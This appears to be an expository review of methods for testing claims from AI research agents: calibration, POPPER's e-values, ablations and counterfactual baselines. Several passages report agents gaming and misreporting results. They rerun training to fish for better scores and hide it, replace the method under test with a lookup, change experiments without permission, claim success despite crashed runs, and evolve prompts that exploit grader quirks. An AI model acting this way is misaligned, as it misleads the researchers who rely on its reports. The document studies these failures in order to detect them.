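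Comparing only the two p-values is also a mistake. Suppose the agent uses 4,000 questions of each kind and finds a gain of 1.2 points with entities and 0.8 without, each with a standard error of 0.5. The first gain is significant and the second is not, so the agent might report that the method helps only with entities. But the gains differ by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the two estimates are independent, which is hardly any evidence that the gain depends on entities.

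Empirical calibration could work for agents too. A researcher could give the agent twenty changes that should have no effect, such as auxiliary losses that predict meaningless labels, and let it develop each one as it would a promising idea. Suppose these changes bring an average gain of 0.5 points, and the gains vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 beyond sampling error. A claimed gain of 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.5 has a conventional z of 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005. The calibrated z is 0.9/√(0.36 + 0.25), or about 1.15, with a p-value of 0.25. Renaming a variable, like using the postcode digit, would leave the agent nothing to tune, so the control would not detect the bias that comes from tuning.

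### POPPER, an agent that designs its own tests

Agents can also derive predictions from a claim and test them. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that does this. One agent reads the hypothesis and descriptions of the available datasets, but not the data themselves, and proposes a measurable implication that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. An LLM judge rejects proposals that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis. A second agent then writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.

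POPPER then converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. The conversion is

e = κ p^(κ−1),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The system multiplies the e-values as the tests come in. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false positives, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a fixed limit.

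This works like betting against the claim that there is no effect. A gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and stakes everything each time has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars. Likewise, with α = 0.1, a false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a product of 10. The agent can therefore check the product after every test and stop when it likes. Doing this with ordinary p-values would inflate the error rate.

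In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. In the second test, ZAP70's activity across tissues was related to that of genes connected with interleukin-2 (p = 0.0088), which brought the product to 2.67. In the fourth, rare variants of ZAP70 were associated with related immune traits (p = 0.00047). This raised the product to 30.78, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis. These figures fit κ = 1/2, with the first and third tests each halving the product.

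Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of the data so that no hypothesis about them could be true. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and set α to 0.1. The table shows results for DiscoveryBench, a collection of published findings from six fields, and for a set of hypotheses about genes and interleukin-2.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | True hypotheses accepted, DiscoveryBench | True hypotheses accepted, interleukin-2 |
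|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 64% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance judge | 13% | 34% | 61% | 90% |
| POPPER with a standard way of combining p-values | 31% | 26% | 74% | 80% |
| A general coding agent | 8% | 0% | 38% | 1% |

POPPER stayed close to the 10% limit, while the versions without e-values or without the relevance judge mostly did not. In a small study of the interleukin-2 hypotheses, it performed about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians and was almost ten times faster. But with a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Huang and colleagues examined 128 failures and found that the most common cause was the agent misreading a p-value.

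A 10% error rate can also leave most of the accepted hypotheses false. If only one in ten hypotheses is true and POPPER accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, 60% of the hypotheses it accepts are false. Huang and colleagues make the same point with a stricter threshold and leave the correction for testing many hypotheses to later work.

### How POPPER's tests differ from negative controls

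POPPER mostly tests for effects where the hypothesis predicts them. A significant result therefore supports the hypothesis, whereas in a negative control it would count against it.

The difference matters when there is a confound. A gene that is active mainly in immune cells will be correlated with many other immune genes, whether or not it regulates any of them. Several of POPPER's tests could then succeed because of the same confound, and multiplying their e-values would only increase the false confidence. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every tested effect is absent if the hypothesis is false. The relevance judge, which is supposed to enforce this assumption, approved 85% of a sample of proposals, while human raters approved 77%.

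POPPER's measured error rates show how often it finds a relationship in noise, not how often a confound misleads it, because the benchmark shuffles every column and so removes confounded relationships along with real ones. For the gene example, a suitable negative control would be an unrelated immune process. If ZAP70 seemed to regulate that process just as strongly, the original evidence would lose most of its value.

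POPPER sometimes includes negative controls in its tests. In one placebo test, the agent checked whether variants near the gene MAK16 were linked to immune traits unusually often by comparing the number of links with the counts for 500 random stretches of DNA of the same length. A random stretch may contain no genes, though, so stretches around other genes would probably have been a fairer comparison.

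### Falsification first

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard for any data analysis that an agent helps produce, under which every claim comes with a record of a serious attempt to refute it. An agent proposes other explanations and runs checks that the claim should fail if it is a product of confounding, selection, measurement error or arbitrary choices in the analysis. Journals would require a version of the analysis that others can run, and would encourage reviewers to have their own agents attack it. A claim that survived would still be a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

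They argue that agents have an advantage in software that is missing in science. A program that does not work fails its tests, so each attempt rules something out, while another analysis of the same dataset usually just adds one more plausible interpretation. They cite POPPER as evidence that automated refutation is feasible, but object that it only reanalyses existing databases. In one error, POPPER found a link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and wrongly counted it as evidence of regulation.

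The standard is a proposal, and Fa and Culjak do not test whether it reduces false claims. The flu study gives some reason for optimism. Existing data can be enough to refute a claim even when they are not enough to establish it, and the study cast serious doubt on a widely reported result without a new experiment.

An agent may choose tests that its claim will survive, as human researchers appear to do. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, examined 377 papers from 11 journals. If there were never a real effect and researchers reported every test, 2.5% of placebo tests should be significant in the same direction as the main result. The figure should have been higher than that, because some of the studies must have had flaws, but the average was 1.29%. In at least 98.9% of the papers, the researchers concluded that the tests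 supported their methods. Some researchers may have properly abandoned a study after a failed test, but the success rate in the published papers is misleading either way.

The formula from Eggers and colleagues shows how much this selection weakens the evidence. Suppose that a flawed study fails each placebo test half of the time and a sound one fails 5% of the time. If a study passes three tests chosen in advance, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of 6.9. If the agent instead runs eight tests and reports three that the study passed, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2, because a flawed study would pass at least three of the eight 86% of the time.

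If a second agent chose the tests, and succeeded only by refuting the claim, the first agent couldn't pick easy ones. But the second agent would have an incentive to pick tests too imprecise to detect a real effect, or to search for defensible analysis choices that shrink the estimate. In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment, the agent that set out to find no link made such choices and brought the estimate close to zero. Both agents should therefore have to fix their analyses in advance, state how large an effect each test could detect, and show with a positive control that the test can detect an effect of that size.

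## Ablations: removing the claimed cause

Agents such as The AI Scientist run ablations routinely, since removing one part of a finished method often requires only a small change to the code. A lower score after the removal shows that the effect depends on that part in that configuration, but it doesn't show that the part works the way the agent says.

### What a lower score shows

Suppose an agent removes its auxiliary loss from the finished recipe and accuracy falls from 62.4% to 61.1%. If repeated runs rule out chance, this model needs the loss to reach 62.4% on this test with these settings. But the ablation doesn't show why the loss helps. Removing the loss removes all of its effects, so accuracy would fall whether the loss improved entity tracking or only made training steadier.

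*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tests a system that operates a computer by itself, switching off one mechanism at a time. The score fell without the mechanism for verifying actions, but the lost points did not trace to a missing check. A reader who saw only the scores would naturally have credited the checks with the higher score. Each version also ran only once, so the drop may have been luck.

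Testing an explanation by looking at individual failures, as that study did, takes little extra work. If the auxiliary loss helps with entity tracking, most of the questions the model newly gets wrong without it should be ones where it confuses one person or object with another. Any two training runs disagree on some questions, so the researcher should compare these new errors with the questions the model newly gets right.

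Sometimes the score mainly measures what the removed part produces. *FirstResearch* (2026) describes a system that forms research questions and backs them with "certificates". Without the certificates, the system's score fell from 4.80 to 0.92 out of 5. But the benchmark mostly measures the quality of the main question and of the test that could refute it, which is what the certificates are for. The drop is therefore weak evidence that certificates lead to better research. A version called CertificateOnly scored 4.90, slightly more than the full system. Despite its name, it kept most of the earlier steps and left out only the later reviews and updates.

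The same removal can also matter a great deal on one task and much less on another, so a report that calls one part "the key component" should state the task. *AutoScientists* (2026) removed parts of a team of agents while holding the total computing budget fixed. Without feedback between agents, the correlation between predicted and measured protein binding fell from 0.87 to 0.71, the worst result of any removal on that task. On a task about communication between cells, making the agents work independently did the most damage.

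### Parts that can replace each other

Removing one part at a time can make two useful parts both look useless. Suppose the agent added both the auxiliary loss and entity markers, which tag every mention of the same person with the same number. The table shows invented accuracies for two possible cases, with all other settings equal.

| Version | Either change is enough | Each change needs the other |
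|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Loss only | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Markers only | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Both | 62.4% | 62.4% |

In the middle column, removing either change from the full system lowers the score by only 0.1 points, because the other change alone provides almost all of the gain. An agent that tested each removal separately would conclude that neither change matters, although removing both lowers the score by 1.4 points. In the last column, removing either change lowers the score by the full 1.4 points. The two losses add up to 2.8 points, twice the actual gain.

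Adding one change at a time to the bare system has the opposite weakness. In the middle column, each change appears to add 1.3 points, or 2.6 in total, while in the last column neither change appears to help.

A full factorial design tests every combination, so it can measure the interaction between the changes:

I = Y(both) − Y(loss only) − Y(markers only) + Y(neither).

If the two effects simply add up, I is zero. Here it is −1.2 points in the middle column, which means the benefits overlap, and +1.4 in the last, which means each change increases the other's benefit.

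One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from economics, which averages each change's contribution over the orders in which the agent could have added the changes. In the middle column, the loss adds 1.3 points if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.7. In the last column, it adds 0 or 1.4, which also averages 0.7. Since two different cases can have the same average, a report should include all four scores.

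The number of versions in a factorial design doubles with each added part. Five parts need 32 versions, or 160 training runs with five seeds each, while removing one part at a time needs only six versions. A compromise is to remove each part and each pair of parts, which takes 16 versions. This detects two parts that can substitute for each other, but could miss cases where any one of three parts is enough.

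### Conditions for a fair ablation

The agent chose its learning rate and other settings while the auxiliary loss was in place, so they may suit that version best. For a fair comparison, the version without the loss should get the same number of tuning runs. An ablation without retuning shows only whether the finished recipe still works with a component removed.

Removing a layer also makes a model smaller and faster to train, so a drop in performance may only show that bigger models do better. To control for this, the researcher can widen the remaining layers until the model has as many parameters as the original, and adjust the length of training until the computing time matches too.

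Replacing the part with an inert one that has the same size and uses the same compute is often better than just removing it. The replacement could be the same loss with scrambled entity labels for an auxiliary loss, or unrelated notes of the same length for an agent's memory. If the inert version keeps the gain, as random rewards did for some Qwen models, the agent's explanation is doubtful. However, an inert part can do harm, because scrambled labels may teach the model nonsense. Testing plain removal as well can detect this harm, because the inert version will score lower than the version with the part removed.

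Ablations need repeats as much as they need matching. *YouRA* (2026) removed or replaced four components of a research agent and compared the results across 30 combinations of language model and task. For each change, a permutation test randomly flipped the signs of the 30 score differences instead of shuffling labels. All four changes significantly lowered the overall score, even after correction for running four tests. The drops did not reliably differ in size, so the study supports a contribution from every component but not a ranking of them.

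Failed runs can distort the comparison. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) tested an agent on ten research topics, with up to three attempts at each. Without its mechanism for repairing errors, the agent finished only six topics, which tended to be the easier ones. Averaging quality over only the finished topics would therefore make the weakened agent look better than it is. The researcher should compare both versions on the same six topics and report the completion rate separately. Taking the best of several attempts also hides how often each version does badly.

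Finally, the report should state the smallest difference that the design can detect. With n seeds per version and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, a two-sided test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

d = 2.8 σ √(2/n).

If σ is 0.6 points, the smallest difference that five seeds per version can detect is about 1.1 points. In practice it is slightly larger, because five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Detecting a difference of half a point takes about 23 seeds per version. An agent that runs five seeds and finds "no significant drop" therefore has not shown that the part is useless.

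### Agents that replace the method they should test

An ablation is meaningless if the method never ran. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by having their system, ABE-Ralph, reproduce 30 well-known machine learning methods. For each method, the agent received a file listing the original claims, datasets, baselines, essential code modules, expected results and computing budget. The example file allows only 18 hours on a laptop graphics card.

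ABE-Ralph then checked each run in three ways. A program compared the numbers with the expected ones, a language model judged whether the report supported the claims, and another program searched the code for the essential modules. About 93% of the runs executed successfully, but only 13 of the 30 passed all the checks. The other 17 had 33 faults in total.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
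| The agent stopped early | 16 | It ran 4 of 12 planned conditions for an image generator. |
| The agent changed the experiment without permission | 6 | It trained a summarisation model from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the pretrained version. |
| The core method or an essential comparison was missing | 5 | It never ran the baselines for a method of learning from unlabelled images. |
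| The small scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | An image model that needs a lot of training data lost to older designs. |
| The results had the wrong label or file name | 2 | It saved accuracy as "acc". |

Eleven of the 17 runs had a missing core or an unauthorised change, the faults most likely to mislead. Four were only incomplete, and a wrong label is a clerical error. The classification is rough because the system assigns faults by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "upper bound".

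One case involves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. According to the paper's summary, the language model failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up exact matches and still reached the expected scores. Three changes would expose such a lookup.

| Change | A working language model | A lookup in its place |
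|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's trained weights with random ones | The score collapses | The score stays the same |
| Empty the lookup table | The score stays the same | The score collapses |
| Reword the questions | The score falls slightly | The score collapses |

The first row is the most useful because the researcher doesn't need to know that the lookup exists. If random weights don't lower performance, something other than the trained model is producing the answers. Searching the code gives weaker evidence, since a module can be present without affecting the output. A lookup based on question numbers would still work after the questions were reworded, so the researcher should also rerun the method without access to the answer file.

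The appendix of *Beyond Execution* describes the same run differently. In that account, the language model answered from memory when the search failed and got 1.8% of those answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when the search succeeded. The search may have failed on the harder questions, so this comparison can't replace an ablation of the search step. A fair test would give the model irrelevant passages of similar length for the same questions.

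In another run, a shallower version of U-Net, a model that outlines structures in medical images, did better than the full model. Yu and colleagues count this as a fault because it contradicts the original claim that the full depth is needed. But the ablation result may well have been correct for the small amount of data the agent used. It would be a mistake to generalise from it to the larger datasets that the original claim was about.

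Yu and colleagues also ablated their own three checks. Removing the language model's review lowered the average score of 44.2 by 5.5 points, removing the code check lowered it by 1.6, and removing the numerical check lowered it by 0.7. They conclude that the review is the most important. But the versions differed in more than the checks. For example, the version without the code check also skipped the search for existing code and the guidance on how to use it, so its score may have dropped because the agent had less help. These other differences also affect the ranking of the three checks.

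### Ablations that guide an agent's search

Agents can use ablations to decide what to try next. The system that Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCast*, describe develops models that forecast time series such as electricity use. It picks the best existing model for the task, identifies the parts that contribute to its predictions, and removes them one at a time. Every version uses the same data, training rules and error measure m. The effect of removing part a from the starting model b is

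Δ(a) = m(a removed) − m(b).

If removing the part clearly raises error, that is a reason to keep what it does. A fall in error suggests that the part is redundant or wrong for the task, and a small change doesn't settle whether the part is useful. If the modified program crashes, the agent records an engineering problem and draws no conclusion about the part.

These rules are sensible, especially the last one, but removing one part at a time would still miss cases where two parts can each make up for the loss of the other. Removing either part alone would change the result only slightly, so the agent might wrongly conclude that both contribute little.

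In EvoCast, a language model proposes and codes each change, but an ordinary program decides whether the new model replaces the old one. The new model must improve on the old one over several seeds. An improvement in a single run that fails this test is recorded as "unstable".

Xu and colleagues then removed five parts of EvoCast itself, one at a time, and had each version forecast pedestrian numbers in Melbourne. The full system reduced the squared error from 0.1852 to 0.1626. With one part removed, the final error was between 0.1733 and 0.1850. Compared with the full system's final error, the five increases add up to about 0.071, three times the full system's improvement of 0.023. This resembles the last column of the entity example, where each part needs the other, so the increases can't be treated as shares of the improvement.

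The worst version lacked the programs that control how experiments run. It used 17 times as many tokens as the full system, so a smaller budget cannot explain its result. But luck might explain some of the differences between versions. Xu and colleagues measured each final model with three seeds, but reported only one research run per version. A second run of the full system could have followed different ideas and ended with a worse model.

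### Who gets credit for 27 points?

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent for about ten weeks as it redesigns an image classifier. The agent changed one thing at a time, kept the change if accuracy improved and undid it otherwise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The paper divides this 26.92-point gain among the accepted changes.

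| Change | Credited gain in points |
|---|---|
| Feedforward layers, which process each token separately | 21.41 |
| Training settings | 2.58 |
| A convolutional shortcut | 0.81 |
| Extra training signals inside the network | 0.74 |
| All other changes | 1.38 |

The numbers add up exactly, but they would do so in any order. If Y₀ is the starting accuracy and Yₖ the accuracy after k accepted changes, then

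(Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + … + (Yₖ − Yₖ₋₁) = Yₖ − Y₀.

Each term measures what a change added to the model as it stood at the time. The sum therefore describes the agent's sequence of changes and does not measure what each one contributes to the final model.

One of the agent's own experiments shows how large the gap can be. Adding the feedforward layers at the start brought a gain of 21.41 points. When the agent later removed them from its best model, which had reached 95.10%, the loss was only 1.07 points. If the agent removed the layers everywhere, the improved model could reach about 94% without the change credited with four-fifths of the gain. By then, other changes presumably provided much of the same benefit.

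Model size could also explain the early gain. Feedforward layers add parameters, and the model grew from 1.72 million parameters at the start to 5.99 million at 95.10%. A fair ablation would compare the feedforward layers with other layers of the same size.

Early changes also have more room to improve the score. Halving the original model's errors would have added 15 points, while halving the errors of a model with 95.10% accuracy would add about 2.5. A table of points gained therefore favours whatever the agent tried first.

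The smallest gains may not be real. Two of the accepted changes each raised accuracy by 0.12 points, or 12 images on the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. Because the agent kept only changes that scored better, the accepted gains probably include some good luck. Retraining the final model on new seeds, with and without each change, would remove this bias.

Some effects reversed on a harder dataset with a larger model. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered the score by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which the agent accepted each change and retesting the most important ones when those conditions change. They acknowledge that they studied only one long run, and that differences in the training and evaluation rules may explain some of the reversals.

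The table is still a useful history of the search because it shows that the agent found its biggest improvement almost immediately. To credit a change with part of the final accuracy, the agent would have to remove it from the final model, add it to a tuned starting model, and test the few largest changes together.

### How agents plan ablations and respond to them

Agents seem to be better at running ablations than at choosing them. *AblationBench* has one set of 83 tasks in which a language model reads a paper's method section and proposes ablations, and another set of 350 in which it reads a full paper and looks for missing ones. The best system in 2025 found 45% of the original ablations on average, below human level. Prompting a model to reason step by step worked better than using an agent. These results predate the current models, and an ablation missing from the original list may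 still be a good one.

Agents do better with a narrower task. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that first reproduces a published model of how cells respond to changes and then removes parts of it. Across three such models, the agent identified the parts that mattered for performance with 93.3% accuracy. Reproducing the published result first is a good habit because an ablation of a broken copy doesn't show which parts matter in the original.

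Agents also run ablations unprompted. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent almost always proposed one after accepting a change. The agent in *ScientistTwo* (2026) uses ablations to refine its hypotheses before it writes the paper. But once an agent uses ablations to decide what to keep, they are part of the search. The agent may have kept a component because the run without it had an unlucky seed, so the finished method needs a new set of ablations.

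It is less clear whether agents give up a claim when the results go against it. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the agent was supposed to show that a training method called PPO could control simulated robots. All nine robot runs crashed, but the agent's report still claimed success, based only on the much simpler task of balancing a pole. In the run with the missing image baselines, the agent concluded that the method beat chance, although the original claim was that it beat other methods.

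Both agents lacked valid evidence for their claims, but neither was defending a mechanism against contrary evidence from its own ablation. An agent that can ignore nine crashes could presumably also ignore an ablation that contradicts its claim.

An agent can also acknowledge a problem in its notes and then fail to act on it. Near the end of the image project, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another small variation of the same design. An agent that honestly reports a failed ablation may therefore still not change its claim.

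It is safer to decide what each result will mean before running the ablation, and to have a program or a person apply the rule, as EvoCast does when it accepts new models. For the auxiliary loss, the rule might be that the agent withdraws the performance claim unless the loss adds at least half a point over a retuned model without it. If the loss passes this test but works equally well with scrambled entity labels, the agent may keep the performance claim but must delete the sentence about entity tracking.

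## Counterfactual baselines: what would have happened without the idea

An agent that uses forty runs to develop an auxiliary loss may end up with a better model even if the loss does nothing, because the improvement can come from tuning other settings or from a lucky run. For a counterfactual baseline, the researcher uses another forty runs to improve the original model without the loss.

### What the baseline should get

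The baseline needs the same starting model, data, computing time, tuning and number of attempts as the new method. Computing time depends on both the number of runs and the length of each. If an auxiliary loss makes each training run take twice as long, the baseline should also train for twice as long.

The experimenter also has to decide what a fresh agent may do with the baseline's forty runs. If it may only tune existing settings, the comparison shows whether the auxiliary loss beats ordinary tuning. Letting it try anything except the auxiliary loss is a harder test, which shows whether the loss was better than whatever else the agent would have found. An idea can work and still fail this test, because the fresh agent may find something equally good.

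Unequal tuning misled human researchers before AI agents wrote papers. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, cite two examples. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom gave several language model designs the same extensive automatic tuning, and the LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-examined metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together. Papers had reported large advances over several years, but a fair comparison showed only marginal improvement.

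A benchmark can enforce some of this matching automatically. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 140 tasks in which an agent tries to improve one part of a machine learning system, such as an optimiser or a loss, and can edit only the code for that part. The benchmark freezes the evaluation code and restricts shared training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, to fixed ranges. If a task allows changes to the model itself, a program counts the trainable parameters and rejects any submission above a ceiling based on the baseline's size. Under such a rule, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could not have improved its image classifier just by making it bigger.

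Each task includes at least three strong methods designed by people as baselines, and each must reach its published performance inside the same restricted code. Otherwise a new idea might look good only because the old method was implemented incorrectly. Agents running models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are now several versions old, were far from reliably beating the human methods and were better at tuning than at inventing new methods.

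However, a network can use more computation without exceeding a limit on parameters, for instance by applying the same layer twice. MLS-Bench also controls the number of attempts less tightly than model size. An agent can test several versions and choose which one to submit, while the baselines are fixed reproductions of published methods.

### The best of twenty unchanged runs

Suppose a researcher trains the original model 20 times and changes nothing except the random seed. The scores vary around 61.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If they follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected score of the best of n runs is

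μ + s mₙ, where mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The formula adds up the cases in which one run scores x and the other n − 1 score less. For 20 runs, mₙ is about 1.87, so the best run should score about 0.75 points above the average. Comparing this run with an average one would show a gain of about 0.75 points even if the method were identical to the baseline.

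| Number of unchanged runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average | Chance of a lead of at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.34 points | 2% |
| 5 | 0.47 points | 3% |
| 10 | 0.62 points | 6% |
| 20 | 0.75 points | 12% |
| 100 | 1.00 points | 46% |

The lead grows slowly with the number of runs but in direct proportion to their spread, so measuring the spread is important. The best of 20 unchanged runs has a 0.5% chance of matching the auxiliary loss's gain of 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.4 points, and an 18% chance if it is 0.6.

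The researcher can fairly compare either the best of 20 runs from each method or the averages of those runs. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.30 points for the best runs and 0.13 for the averages, so comparing averages is much more precise. Comparing the best runs also favors methods with more variable results. If a change left the average alone but increased the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6 points, its best run would be expected to score 0.37 points higher than the best run without the change.

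The gap between models can depend heavily on whether we compare their average scores or their best runs. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on seven models three times each on 36 long research and engineering tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 in average score, but by only 0.122 when each model's best run counted. The weaker models could often reach a good solution but did so less consistently. Comparing only the best runs would therefore understate the difference to expect from a single run.

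### Reruns in InnovationEval

Two agents inflated their results in this way in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. They had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong baseline with it. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen the SDPO paper.

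When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and reported the better results. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its paper mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the scores, and Sol's paper did not mention them. Epoch could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

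Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. These corrections address different problems, so the drop from 35% to 15% does not measure the effect of the reruns alone.

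According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately, which inflates a score more than choosing the one model with the best average. Suppose there are four datasets, 20 unchanged runs, and a standard deviation of 0.4 points on each dataset. If scores on different datasets are independent, a run's average over the four has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, because random highs and lows partly cancel. The run with the best average should then beat the mean of all the runs by about 0.37 points. Picking the best run for each dataset raises that expected gain to about 0.75 points, and the reported average may not be one that any single model achieved.

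The agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. Their papers described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents' own reasoning had drawn on. A best-of-twenty correction does not help with this. Li and colleagues had language models judge the novelty of each model's best solution to each of their 36 tasks, and the judges counted only 3 of the 252 solutions as novel approaches.

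Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO without crediting it, and it also searched the starting code for the method's name. It still did not match the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper to read. The evaluation covers one invention and a few agents, so it is better evidence of how an agent can inflate a result than of how often agents do so.

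### Gains that one sentence can reproduce

In agent evolution, a program improves an agent without retraining its language model. The program proposes changes to the agent's prompts, notes or tools, scores the changed agent on a set of tasks, and keeps the changes that score best. Papers have credited this method with gains of 10 to 40 percentage points on some benchmarks. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest of these gains to find out where they came from. The audit covered twelve benchmarks, including the spreadsheet test SpreadsheetBench, and used three language models.

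A language model flagged suspicious instructions in the evolved prompts and notes, and the researchers checked them by hand. For the baseline, they added only the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible for the gain to the original agent. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, this rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the scoring. For example, some graders accepted only one answer format, so an agent could gain many points just by using it. Other rules suited an unofficial version of a benchmark that came with the evolution method. When Zeng and colleagues restored the official scoring or graded answers by their meaning, the median gain of the same evolved agents fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. On four benchmarks they also evolved agents from scratch under the repaired scoring, and the gains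 did not return.

There were exceptions, and a median of 90% means that the sentence recovered no more than that in about half of the combinations. On several benchmarks, the original agent also did so well under the repaired scoring that evolution had little room to help, so a gain near zero there is weak evidence against it. Evolution also deserves credit for finding the sentence, which came from the evolved agent. The experiment shows that the large gains mostly came from one rule about the test, so they are poor evidence that the agent got better at the work.

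Smaller gains can be hard to distinguish from variation between runs. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of the variation, and only 6 averaged more than one run of evolution. To estimate how many runs such a comparison needs, they separated τ, the standard deviation in true quality between agents from different evolution runs, from σ, the standard deviation when the same agent retakes the test. The formula for the smallest difference that an ablation can detect also applies here, with τ² + σ² in place of σ². To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points, each method needs about 5 evolution runs on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. In a simulation with one run per method, the best of four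 methods on Terminal-Bench came first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

If both sources of variation follow bell curves, the same two quantities also give the expected share of a winner's lead that is real, τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the example with 20 unchanged training runs, if half of the variance comes from differences between the trained models and half from luck on the test, about 0.37 points of the winner's 0.75-point lead should survive a fresh test. The winning model is then slightly better than average, but only because someone picked the highest scorer of the twenty.

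Zeng and colleagues also built a best-of-many baseline for agent evolution. A program wrote 100 "skills" (instructions for an agent), and they tried each one 16 times on each of ten tasks. With a two-hour limit, one randomly chosen skill gave an estimated success rate of 49.2%. Keeping the best of the 100 for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%, an apparent gain of 12.6 points. The researchers then calculated what the same selection would produce if all 100 skills were equally good. The real skills beat this baseline by about 3 points, so luck could account for roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain.

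Even so, some skills were genuinely better, but they were hard to identify. In a separate pool of skills, comparing two on one attempt each identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is recognising improvements, not proposing them.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A tuned baseline tests only the alternatives that someone thought of trying. Ning and colleagues propose a procedure, the Discovery Certification Protocol, that accepts any valid route to the same score. It has four steps:

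1. **Fix the rules.** Before the research starts, the researcher records the task, model, tools, budget, baseline and criteria for success.
2. **Score the result on sealed test data.** The agent commits to a final output before anyone sees its score, x. The output must beat the baseline by a margin set in advance.
3. **Let fresh agents try.** They use the same model, tools and budget, and receive the starting information and every web page that the first agent read. They do not see its research history and cannot make new measurements. If any of them produces a valid output that scores at least x − ε, where ε is a small tolerance, it has recovered the result and the claim fails.
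4. **Compare truthful with uninformative feedback.** Pairs of fresh agents continue from the same saved point. One agent in each pair sees real measurements, and the other receives neutral messages that contain none.

Passing the second and third steps earns a "Core" pass, and passing the fourth as well earns an "Evidence" pass. The effect of feedback in the fourth step is

Δ = E[u(truthful) − u(neutral) | c],

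where u is 1 if an agent reaches the target score and 0 if not, and c is the saved point. Since the first agent's own success might have been lucky, these pairs also show how often a new agent with real measurements can repeat it.

In an early test, one fresh agent refuted the first agent's result on a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items without exceeding several limits. Without any of the first agent's history, it found two different valid solutions that were good enough. An ablation of the first agent's method could not have revealed this, because removing a component does not show whether a completely different approach would work.

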